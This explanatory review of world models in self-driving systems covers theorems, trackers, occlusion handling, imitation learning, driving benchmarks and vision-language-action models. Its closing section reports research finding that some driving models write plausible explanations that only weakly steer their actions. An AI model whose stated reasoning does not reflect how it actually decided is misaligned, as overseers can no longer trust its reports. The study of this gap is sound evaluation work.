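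Researchers have tried at least twice to repair the theorem. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates consistently. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. The observer partly invents them, and they may be trivial. For example, an observer could describe a car that drives slowly past every van as always believing that a child might be there. That description would fit what the car does but reveal nothing about its software.

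Wentworth instead adds conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information has to arrive in stages, so that the regulator must keep some of it for later. The decisions it might face later must also vary enough that any two different beliefs would call for different actions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, a regulator that decides optimally while storing as little as possible has to store the equivalent of a belief state.

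Traffic does deliver information in stages, and a glimpse of a child can matter for slowing, overtaking or parking. But no car decides optimally, and its computer need not store only the minimum. The result indicates what a very good memory would have to contain, but a car can be safe with a much less complete one.

### What robust and general agents must know

Two papers from Google DeepMind infer what an agent must have learned from what it can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change. They describe the surroundings with a causal graph, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. In such a graph, school closing time would influence how many children are on the pavement, which would influence the chance that one is behind the van. The changes are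 interventions, such as fixing one of these variables or adding noise to it. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the graph. Their method applies mixtures of interventions and finds the points where the best decision changes. For the van, we could imagine placing a child behind it in a growing share of trials and noting the share at which the car begins to slow. Each of these points gives information about the underlying probabilities, and enough of them determine at least every part of the graph that affects how well the agent does. In almost all environments, the reconstruction is exact if the decisions are perfect. If they are slightly worse, it has small errors and may miss weak causal links.

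Driving meets some of these conditions. The agent may see only part of its surroundings, so the theorem allows for a van blocking the view. But the theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, and a car that slows changes both its own view and what the driver behind does. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be made to work without this assumption.

The robustness requirement is harder to meet, because the agent must cope with every such change to every variable. The Finnish and Swedish drivers who failed to look right for cyclists couldn't cope with one new kind of cycle lane, yet they could still drive. A car company can also avoid part of the requirement by retraining its software for each new city. The theorem explains why a policy built from habits might fail in a new place, but it doesn't show that a car needs a causal model to pass vans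 safely on familiar streets.

Richens and colleagues (2025) vary the goals and keep the surroundings the same. Their agent receives instructions such as "reach this state, then that one", with up to n steps, as well as either-or combinations of them. It succeeds at each with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. To extract what the agent knows, they offer it a choice between two goals. One is that a certain action leads to a certain result at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is that it does so more than k times. The agent commits itself with its opening move, and the value of k at which it switches reveals how likely it takes the result to be. If the true probability is P, the error in the extracted figure is at most

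√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.07 on an event that happens half the time. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.00015, which is 150 times the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The agent would have to handle goals of more than two million steps to bring the limit down to the event's probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn some rare transitions, and a child stepping out from behind a van is one such transition.

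Their other assumptions don't suit driving either. The agent must see the whole state of the world, and probabilities must stay constant. Every state must also be reachable from every other, but no series of actions leads back from a fatal collision. Finally, the agent must handle a wider range of goals than a taxi does. Passengers ask for different destinations, but they don't ask to visit the same junction a hundred times and get a green light on exactly forty of those visits.

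The paper also proves that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no world model. Driving past a van requires looking further ahead, because the benefit of slowing down comes a second or two later.

The result is more robust than its assumptions suggest, at least in a toy environment. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the models extracted from them still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

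Cifuentes drops the requirement that the agent can see everything, and the theorem still holds even if all states look identical. This result depends on the goals referring to the true states, so that the agent has to answer questions about things it can't observe. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent would not need to know the underlying world. The set-up also doesn't penalise slowness, and Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make the result false. Any realistic version would need such a penalty, because passing a van involves trading time against risk.

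Together, the theorems make it plausible that a system able to do many different things over long periods has learned a good deal about how its world works. This knowledge could be implicit in the policy. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. But the theorems' guarantees are weakest for rare events that happen out of sight.

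### Three views of what is missing

Yann LeCun's best-known argument for world models is that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems need far more data. He attributes the difference to what the teenager already knows from years of watching how objects and people behave.

This shows that a world model lets a driver learn from fewer examples, but not that a car without one couldn't learn the same behaviour from more. In those 20 hours, learners also mainly learn to control the car, and beginners are bad at anticipating hidden hazards. LeCun's argument is most persuasive where examples are scarce. If a child runs out from behind a van once in a million passes, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each passed 100 vans a day outside schools would meet one such child every ten days. That is too few for trial and error, particularly when an error means hitting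 the child, so it helps a great deal to know already that children run after balls.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US highway safety agency, thinks that current methods also lack judgement under uncertainty. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that a probability estimate is no substitute for it, because the software can't assess whether its estimate is good enough to act on. In one of her examples, from June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The car hit the robotaxi, and passengers in both vehicles were injured. In another, from March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to work out where the rear should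 be, and had rejected correct lidar readings.

Cummings is right that acting well requires some sense of when a prediction is unreliable. A belief state can represent uncertainty only among the possibilities it includes, and an articulated bus may not be one of them. But both cars in her examples made predictions and relied on them too much, so the examples are not evidence that the cars lacked an internal model. In the bus crash, a simpler car that braked for whatever its lidar detected might have done better.

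The roboticist Rodney Brooks held a similar position. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that moved around offices unsupervised. Many parallel activities controlled each robot, each connected directly to sensing and action, with no central description of the room. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model", so a robot that needs to know something can look. In the fuller version quoted by A History of AI, the reason is that the world is always up to date and contains every detail.

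Brooks was objecting to something narrower than the slogan suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all. It also quotes his description of what traditional AI considered necessary, an objective model containing separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time. The list of road users in a modular driving system is a model of this kind.

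The van example shows when Brooks's approach works. At 10 metres per second, the car sees the child 4 metres too late, but at 7 it sees the child in time. A car can rely on looking if it never drives faster than its view allows. Brooks's robots moved through offices, where stopping to look again does little harm.

### Rules for the worst case

Engineers can turn that condition into a rule. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes one of the best-known sets of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS defines safe distances mathematically, and a car that comes closer is by definition in a dangerous situation and has to respond. Such rules put a limit on a hazard without estimating how likely it is. For the van, the software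 would assume that somebody is there and choose a speed at which the car could still stop.

It is difficult to decide how bad a worst case the car should plan for. With the same reaction time and brakes as before, the car can travel at no more than 4.8 metres per second if a child might appear 4 metres ahead, and 1.6 metres per second, roughly walking pace, if the child might appear 1 metre ahead. No speed protects a child who runs into the side of the car. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, states that the rules should allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car would block traffic. The rules therefore can't cover everything that is physically possible, and must specify which behaviour a car may reasonably expect from others.

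*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that RSS aims only to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, since no car can prevent every accident by its own behaviour. Related methods calculate all the places that other road users could reach, but leave out behaviour for which the other party alone would be to blame. The mathematical guarantee of safety in *Vision Zero* holds only if everyone follows the rules, which a child chasing a ball does not do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into formal logic, describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

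Someone still has to decide whether the rule should allow for a child running out from beside a van outside a school, and whether it should do the same for a van on a motorway. That decision is a judgement about likelihood and harm, even if nobody writes down a probability. The people who write the rule make this judgement in advance for whole classes of streets, and the car then applies the rule without understanding what a ball in the road means.

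### How much of a model the van demands

A car needs neither memory nor a model if its only aim is never to hit a child who steps out at least 8 metres ahead. It can drive at 7 metres per second past anything that might hide a person. If it also has to keep up with traffic, it must slow down only where someone is more likely to step out. It can identify some of these places from cues in the current view, but it has to remember cues that are no longer visible.

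Memory and caution may be enough to pass a single van safely. The software could store a mark meaning "child behind this van" and slow down while the mark is set. On a real street, though, it would have to keep each mark attached to the right van as the car moves, and delete the mark if the child came out on the far side. It would also have to decide how long to keep a mark when nobody appears, which depends on how long children tend to stay behind vans. Software that does all this is inferring what it can't observe and predicting what may follow, so it has a small world model in the sense used here. Even a worst-case rule includes a little of such a model, because the software has to work out which areas are hidden and how far somebody could come out of them.

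The arguments and theorems don't require this model to be explicit, and a trained network with enough memory could hold the same information. The practical advantage of an explicit model is that it is easier to check. The dangerous event is so rare that a company could drive its cars for a long time before finding out that its network stops tracking children once they are behind vans. With an explicit list of road users, an engineer could check whether a hidden child is still on it.

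## How do driving systems keep track of hidden and moving road users?

In modular driving systems, a program called a tracker keeps a record, or track, of each road user the sensors have detected and updates it several times a second. In *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues (2020) describe the tracker's output as a "dynamic representation of the world" for the planning software. Engineers largely design this partial world model by hand, deciding what a track contains, how each type of road user is assumed to move and how long to keep the track of one that is hidden.

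### The tracking loop

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, built a deliberately simple tracker as a baseline for others. It repeats five steps with every new lidar frame:

1. A trained detector draws a box around each object it recognises, with a position, size, heading and confidence score.
2. The tracker predicts where every existing track should be by now, assuming that each object has kept its velocity.
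3. It pairs boxes with predicted positions, looking for the best overall fit and rejecting poor matches.
4. It corrects each matched track using the new box.
5. It treats leftover boxes as possible new objects and leftover tracks as objects that may have gone.

Most trackers predict and correct with a Kalman filter. This is a version of the belief update described earlier, in which the belief is a bell curve with a best estimate and a spread.

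Suppose the tracker places a cyclist 20 metres along the road, give or take 0.3 metres, riding at 5 metres per second, give or take 0.8. Each "give or take" is a standard deviation, and its square is the variance. Half a second later, the predicted position is 20 + 5 × 0.5 = 22.5 metres. The prediction is less certain than the old estimate, because an error in the speed has had time to add to the error in the position:

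predicted variance = 0.3² + (0.5 × 0.8)² = 0.25

The detector now reports the cyclist at 23.0 metres, with a typical error of 0.25 metres. The filter calculates how much weight to give this report, a figure called the gain:

gain = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8

corrected position = 22.5 + 0.8 × (23.0 − 22.5) = 22.9 metres

The remaining variance is (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05, so the estimate is now accurate to about 0.2 metres. The cyclist was further along than predicted, so the filter also raises its speed estimate to 5.5 metres per second.

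### Behind the bus

The cyclist then rides behind a parked bus. The detector has nothing to report, so the filter can only predict. If it allows for the rider's speed changing by about 0.5 metres per second every half-second, the estimate develops like this:

| Time since last seen | Estimated position | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22.9 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 s | 28.4 m | 0.9 m |
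| 2 s | 33.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 3 s | 39.4 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 s | 44.9 m | 4.3 m |

The uncertainty grows much as it did for the drivers in Senders's visor experiments, but the calculation allows only for gradual changes of speed. If the rider brakes to a halt over the first 5 metres, the estimated position after three seconds is more than 11 metres too far along the road, nearly four times the stated uncertainty.

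The tracker eventually deletes the track. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the documentation for *multi_object_tracker* gives a default track lifetime of one second. The cyclist needs more than two seconds to pass a 12-metre bus, so with that setting the track would disappear before the cyclist came out. *RobMOT* (Nagy, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes a track when its position becomes too uncertain. With a limit of 4 metres on that uncertainty, the cyclist's track would last almost four seconds.

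Deleting the track also discards the tracker's estimate of the cyclist's motion. Weng and colleagues' system starts each new track with a velocity of zero, so if the cyclist reappeared, it would at first treat them as stationary.

### Why trackers forget

Trackers delete tracks quickly partly because of how researchers score tracking. Weng and colleagues got their best results for cars by keeping a track for two frames, or 0.2 seconds, after it stopped matching any detection. When they kept it for three, the number of missed cars fell from 788 to 775, but false positives rose from 365 to 503 and the overall score dropped. Other trackers also count missed frames. The tracker in *1st Place Solutions for Waymo Open Dataset Challenges* (2020) deletes tracks above a maximum age, and *LEGO* (2023) treats an object unmatched for too long as having "naturally disappeared".

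In *Immortal Tracker*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured one problem this habit causes. They examined 2,891 cases in which an existing tracker had given a vehicle a new identity partway through a recording. In 2,890 of them, the tracker had deleted the track too early. Their system never deletes a track, which cut the number of cases to 114. However, it outputs only the tracks that match a detection in the current frame, so that hidden vehicles don't count as false positives. A planner using that output would still have no record of the cyclist behind the bus.

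A track is useful only if its estimate is reasonably good. Nagy and colleagues found that hidden parked cars could drift across the tracker's map. The detector's boxes had shifted slightly from frame to frame, and the filter processed these shifts as motion, which it continued to project after the car went out of view. They reduced the drift by increasing the detector error assumed in the filter, which lowers the gain, so each detection changes the estimate less.

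A tracker's uncertainty estimates can also be badly wrong. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) checked how often the true error exceeded a limit that it should exceed only 5 per cent of the time. It did so 25 per cent of the time in their best-calibrated tracker, and more than 90 per cent of the time in versions tuned only for the standard tracking score. A planner that relied on those estimates would leave too little room around other road users.

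### Training a network to remember

Researchers can also train object permanence into a network. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an end-to-end system that keeps an explicit set of road users. It uses nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long. At any moment, about 30 per cent of the road users in these scenes return no lidar or radar signal. The usual scoring rules count a prediction of such a road user as a false positive, so the usual training and testing do not reward a network for remembering them.

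The system first predicts where its stored road users are now, without using the new images. A second stage updates them from the images, and a third combines the two results, keeping the version of each road user with the higher confidence. Papais and colleagues also added the missing road users to the training data by filling in their paths between sightings or extending those paths for a short time.

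The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The original network scored 0 on hidden road users and the new one scored 0.249, compared with 0.421 on visible ones. Adding the new stages alone left the score for hidden road users at 0. Training the original network on data that included hidden road users raised its score to only 0.021.

The benefit for driving is less clear. Papais and colleagues selected 600 moments when a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path. Their network's planned paths collided with another road user 0.08 per cent of the time, compared with 0.163 per cent for the original network. In 600 samples, that is about half a collision against one, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The software also planned from recordings and never drove the car.

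The added paths assume fairly smooth motion, so they would not teach the network about a cyclist who stops behind a bus. The method also covers only road users that the sensors have already detected, so it would not include a child who was already behind the van when the car turned into the street.

### Free, occupied or unknown

An occupancy map can allow for a child hidden behind a van, because it describes space rather than objects. The software divides the ground into small squares and follows each laser beam outwards. It marks the squares the beam crosses as free, the square where the beam hits something as occupied, and the squares beyond as unknown. The unknown squares behind the van form a shadow that changes shape as the car moves. The map only helps if the planner treats unknown squares differently from free ones.

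A car can use what it saw earlier to narrow down where hidden road users might be. If it saw a patch of pavement empty half a second ago, and pedestrians there move at no more than 2 metres per second, none can now be more than a metre inside the patch's edge. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) builds on earlier work that tracks the possible positions and speeds of hidden traffic in this way.

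The behaviour of visible road users can also provide evidence about hidden ones. If a car in the next lane brakes beside the bus for no visible reason, somebody may be crossing in front of the bus. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that estimate what is in a hidden area from how the traffic around it behaves.

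### Planning for somebody who may not be there

Nyberg and colleagues tested what a planner gains by considering hidden traffic early. In their simulation, a car travels at about 15 metres per second towards the crest of a hill, where its view shortens from 50 metres to 15. A stationary car may be just out of sight. The moving car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. It can stop within 15 metres only if it first slows to about 11.3 metres per second.

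Researchers compared three versions of a planner. The first considered only visible traffic and could not stop in time for a hidden car. The second added a safety check for hidden vehicles, which did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the check stopped it again. The third applied the same check to the car's future positions while choosing a plan. It accepted a plan only if the car would avoid the traffic it expected and could brake safely for anything that might be hidden. This version slowed down early, never needed emergency braking and stopped in time for the hidden car.

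The experiment shows that checking for hidden traffic at the last moment isn't enough. But it covers one simulated lane and assumes that the sensors perfectly detect everything in view. The guarantee also applies only to hidden road users who obey traffic rules and stay within the other assumed limits.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, used probabilities instead. They extended the active inference model of the parked bus, which represents the driver's belief as a set of complete guesses. In one simulation without their changes, the belief that a pedestrian was present fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian. The model had moved its imagined pedestrians into view, then discarded them because no one was visible there. They prevented this by returning each imagined pedestrian to its starting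 point while that point stayed hidden. They also made some of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, freeze or turn back during planning.

They ran each of four methods 600 times in simulation, across five kinds of pedestrian behaviour:

| Method | Runs ending in a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Same, but always slows to a fixed speed near the blind spot | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
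| Network with memory, trained by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference planner | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The trained network had no explicit model of the pedestrian, yet it collided less often than the car with the fixed rule. It took almost the same path every time, which worked whenever the pedestrian rushed out but often failed when the pedestrian behaved differently. The active inference planner adjusted its path according to when the pedestrian appeared.

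The planner's low collision rate depends heavily on how likely it assumes a hidden pedestrian is at the start. Chen and colleagues set this starting belief at 80 per cent, and all five kinds of test included a hidden pedestrian. When the planner started at 20 per cent, it collided in 29.3 per cent of runs, slightly more often than the trained network. When it started at zero, it collided in 75 per cent. The tests also don't show how much time the planner would waste on streets where nobody is hidden.

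Jia and colleagues place possible vehicles in hidden stretches of lane and use a generative model to give them realistic paths that come close to the self-driving car. A second network learns from these scenes to assign a risk score to each point along a lane. The planner then adds a penalty proportional to the risk score times the square of the speed, so halving the speed at a risky point cuts the penalty by three quarters.

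On recorded Waymo scenes, the method reportedly improved the average time to collision by 1.67 times over an earlier method. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed course or speed, so a longer time means a larger safety margin. It does not directly measure how many crashes the method would prevent. The method also places hidden vehicles only in lanes, so it would not represent a child between two parked vans.

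### Several futures for each road user

Prediction networks produce several separate paths for each road user on the list, with a probability or confidence score for each path, because a single best guess can be misleading. If a cyclist approaching a fork is equally likely to go left or right, the average of the two paths leads straight into the divider. The network in *BeyondSight* forecasts six paths for every road user, covering about six seconds.

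The planner can then slow down in case another road user makes an unlikely but dangerous turn. It can't check every combination of paths, though, because ten road users with six possible paths each have about 60 million combinations. According to Nyberg and colleagues, many prediction models use only one high-confidence future, handle rare events poorly and often leave out road users who might emerge from hidden areas.

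A common way of scoring these forecasts counts only the predicted path closest to what happened. A network can therefore score well even if it gave that path a very low probability. This makes the score a poor test of forecasts for a planner that has to weigh a small chance of a serious collision.

### What a track leaves out

Weng and colleagues' tracker describes each object with eleven numbers for its position, size, heading, velocity and confidence score. The object's category often determines how the software predicts its movement. Autoware has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars, large vehicles and unknown objects. It runs the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that a track can switch between them. By default, Autoware estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass the estimate to later stages. If the detector failed to recognise a loose horse,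 those stages might receive the horse's position but not the direction it was running. A change of category can also erase an object's history, as happened before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

Simulated behaviour is limited too. Chen and colleagues programmed pedestrians to hesitate, speed up, turn back, stop or rush out, but a real pedestrian might do something else, such as crouching to pick up a dropped bag. A predictor trained on recordings can learn more varied behaviour, but recordings contain few encounters with people emerging from hidden places.

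The numbers in a track don't represent why somebody is moving. When a ball rolls out from behind a van, the tracker may record a small moving object and predict its path accurately, but the track doesn't link the ball to a child who might be chasing it. Engineers could write a rule for balls, but they would need other rules for an ice-cream van, an open car door and a dog trailing a lead.

Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model trained on both images and text could supply this kind of context. For example, it might detect that a bus has stopped at a crossing and raise the planner's initial estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is hidden.

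## How close are trained driving policies to stimulus and response?

Engineers can also leave out the tracker and its hand-designed records and train one network to turn sensor readings directly into a driving command. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University did this in 1989 with ALVINN, a small network that turned a coarse camera image and some laser distance readings into one of 45 steering directions. In 2016, NVIDIA's DAVE-2 used a larger network to turn a single front camera image into a steering command. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, count these among the earliest demonstrations that a network could replace hand-written driving rules. They add that such networks struggled with rare situations and unfamiliar places.

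Both systems were very close to reactive policies, because neither kept earlier images or predicted what other road users would do. Later policies have more inputs and far more training data, but many still start with imitation learning, whose weaknesses affect what they can learn about things out of view.

### Copying a human driver

In imitation learning, engineers record what a human driver saw and did at N moments. They then adjust the network's internal numbers to make this average as small as possible:

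training error = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (network's action − driver's action)²

The formula contains no term for collisions or lane markings, so the network learns about them only as far as they help it reproduce the driver's actions. Every image comes from a drive in which a human kept correcting the car's course.

Small errors therefore build up once the network is driving. Suppose its steering carries the car 5 centimetres to one side each second, even when the view is familiar. The view is less familiar away from the middle of the lane, so suppose each second also adds half of the existing offset. The car is 5 centimetres off after one second, 24 after three, 66 after five and 104 after six. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane starts with 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line during the sixth second. A test on recordings would show an error of only 5 centimetres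 each time, because every image comes from the middle of the lane.

Longer drives make the problem worse. If a policy has a small probability ε of leaving the recorded path at each step and never recovers, it spends about εT²/2 of the first T steps off the path, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples that number.

NVIDIA reduced the problem in DAVE-2 by adding cameras to the left and right of the central one during training. It paired their images with the steering that would bring the car back to the middle. In DAgger, another remedy, the policy drives and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The company comma.ai instead trains its policy inside a generated world, where the policy must recover from its own errors.

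### Learning the wrong cue

Giving an imitating policy more information can make it drive worse, because it may learn a cue that accompanies the right action instead of the action's cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this error, called causal confusion, with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together, so a network can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until braking starts, so this network has no cue to start braking. If engineers mask the dashboard, the network has to respond to a pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

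Past observations can mislead a policy in the same way the brake light does. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking once every ten seconds, and the policy makes ten decisions a second. A policy that repeats the previous action will be right 99 per cent of the time, but wrong each time the driver reacts to something. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

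De Haan and colleagues cite another team's experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, but only one also received the car's past positions. That network matched held-out recordings better but averaged 6.5 collisions when driving, compared with 3.4 for the other.

The memory a policy needs to account for the hidden child also gives it an easy way to match the recordings without using what is on the road.

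De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to act on every possible selection of its inputs, then using trial drives or an expert's answers to find out which inputs mattered. Researchers have since developed other fixes for particular cases. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), none of these has been shown to work on another case, and causal confusion remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning". When a policy does well on recordings but drives badly, some researchers blame the shift from recorded situations to those its own driving creates, rather than confusion about causes.

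### Driving with the cameras blank

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a common test could reveal little about a policy's use of its cameras. The researchers built a planner that received only the car's speed, acceleration, turning motion and a command such as "turn left", and compared it with two well-known end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, on nuScenes recordings. The test was open-loop, so it measured how far each planned path was from the human driver's but did not measure what would have happened next.

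| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Receives only the car's own motion and the command | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 2.8% |

The planner without cameras matched the full systems on distance mainly because the test was easy. In 73.9 per cent of the data the car was driving straight ahead, so its speed indicated where it would be in three seconds. The last column, a measure Li and colleagues added, shows that the camera-free planner's paths hit the road edge more often than those of UniAD or the unaltered VAD.

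In the last two rows, blank images stopped VAD's perception completely but hardly changed its planned paths, while a false speed reading changed them greatly. VAD had learned to rely mainly on the car's own motion to plan what to do next, the kind of shortcut de Haan and colleagues had described. It is less clear how badly this would have affected its driving, because VAD never controlled the car in the test.

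### Newer tests

Researchers responded with tests that give less credit for following the human's path. NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, still starts from recordings, but leaves out most scenes in which holding speed and direction would do well. It simulates the car following the policy's four-second plan while the other traffic moves as recorded. In its first version, the score, usually multiplied by 100, is:

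score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

On this test, a plan scores zero if it leaves the road or if the car is at fault for hitting another road user. A planner that received only data about the car's own motion scored 65.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers.

*EponaX*, the system that predicts future scenes during training, has since scored 92.5 on NAVSIM, an almost human score. But when it drove about 240 kilometres on four routes in Shanghai, the safety driver had to step in three to five times per 100 kilometres.

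One reason is that the policy makes a single plan, so it never has to respond to what it would see after drifting off course. Navhard, a harder part of NAVSIM's second version, adds artificial images from positions near the end of the plan. *EponaX* scored 48.3 there, compared with 91.8 on the second version's ordinary scenes. The two scores combine their parts differently, so the drop doesn't mean the driving was half as good, but the lower score leaves much more room for improvement.

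Bench2Drive goes further and tests the policy in a closed loop, on short routes in the CARLA simulator. Each route contains a difficult situation, such as a merge or a sudden obstacle. In late 2025, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) described the policy SimLingo as the leader on this test. SimLingo successfully completed about 67 per cent of the routes. Its success rate was near 90 per cent for emergency braking, but only a little over half for merging, overtaking or giving way, where the right action depends on what other road users are about to do as well as on what is in the way now.

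Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset contains 4,021 real clips and focuses on rare situations. People rate possible paths in each scene, so a policy can score well with a sensible path that the recorded driver did not take. Poutine, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge, scored 7.99 out of 10. The test is still open-loop, so a path that raters find reasonable might not lead to a safe drive.

### What current policies receive

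Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text and teach it to produce a driving path, often preceded by a short written explanation. They hope the network's general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving recordings. For example, it may have learned from text that children run after balls.

Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024), built on Google's Gemini, turns camera images into planned paths, detected objects and road layouts, all written as text. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses from a vocabulary of 2,048 short movements. It can plan directly in simple scenes, or first write out a description of the scene, the important objects and other road users' intentions. Alpamayo-R1 writes one or two sentences about its decision and the reasons for it, then a separate part of the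 network generates a path covering about six seconds.

| System | Recent past it receives | Prediction of other road users |
|---|---|---|
| *EponaX* | Three observations | Future scenes, in training only |
| EMMA | Up to four camera frames | No separate forecast of their paths |
| AutoVLA | Four camera frames covering 1.5 seconds; the car's speed, acceleration and past actions | In words, when it writes out its reasoning |
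| Alpamayo-R1 | Two seconds of camera images; the car's past motion | In words, if relevant to the decision |

None of these windows would include the child who walked behind the van four seconds ago. Alpamayo-R1's training text has the same limit, because NVIDIA allowed the explanations in it to cite only causes visible within the two-second window. The rule was meant to stop explanations from referring to events that had not happened yet, but it also excluded "a child went behind that van earlier" as a reason for slowing down.

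A short history can still encourage shortcuts. Li, Tian and colleagues report in *Drive-R1* that vision-language planners tend to rely heavily on past information and can seem to plan well without really understanding the images.

Training with explanations appears to help. On NVIDIA's set of difficult recordings, the best of six paths from Alpamayo-R1 was on average 0.87 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained only on paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent and the other version in 17 per cent. Alpamayo-R1's rate of close encounters with other road users was 3 per cent, plus or minus 2 percentage points, and the other version's was 4 per cent, plus or minus 3, so that difference could be chance. The other traffic in the simulations followed its recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

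### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

An explanation can improve a policy during training without being the reason for a particular action. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached its decision. In their human evaluation of a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths.

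The design of these models makes such a gap possible. In Alpamayo, the part that generates the path has access to the written explanation, but also to the processed camera images and the car's past motion, so it can produce a good path without using the explanation. Zhou and colleagues created AutoVLA's training explanations by showing a larger model what the driver had done and asking it to explain why. A network trained on such examples learns to write plausible reasons, whether or not it uses them.

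In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its path. They let the model write its reasoning, replaced it with text that called for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any change of wording can shift the path a little. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

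In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at its end. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres on average. In AutoVLA, removing the text had more effect than changing its meaning. In ORION, text calling for the opposite action had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. This is convincing for AutoVLA and ORION, but it slightly understates the connection in Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, and 2.1 metres is more than half the width of a lane. Alpamayo-1.5 also responded consistently to three ways of changing the meaning, while the version of Alpamayo-R1 in the test responded strongly to only one. The main difference between the two is that Alpamayo-1.5 had additional training by reinforcement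 learning, in which a model tries answers and receives scores for them. This training may strengthen the connection.

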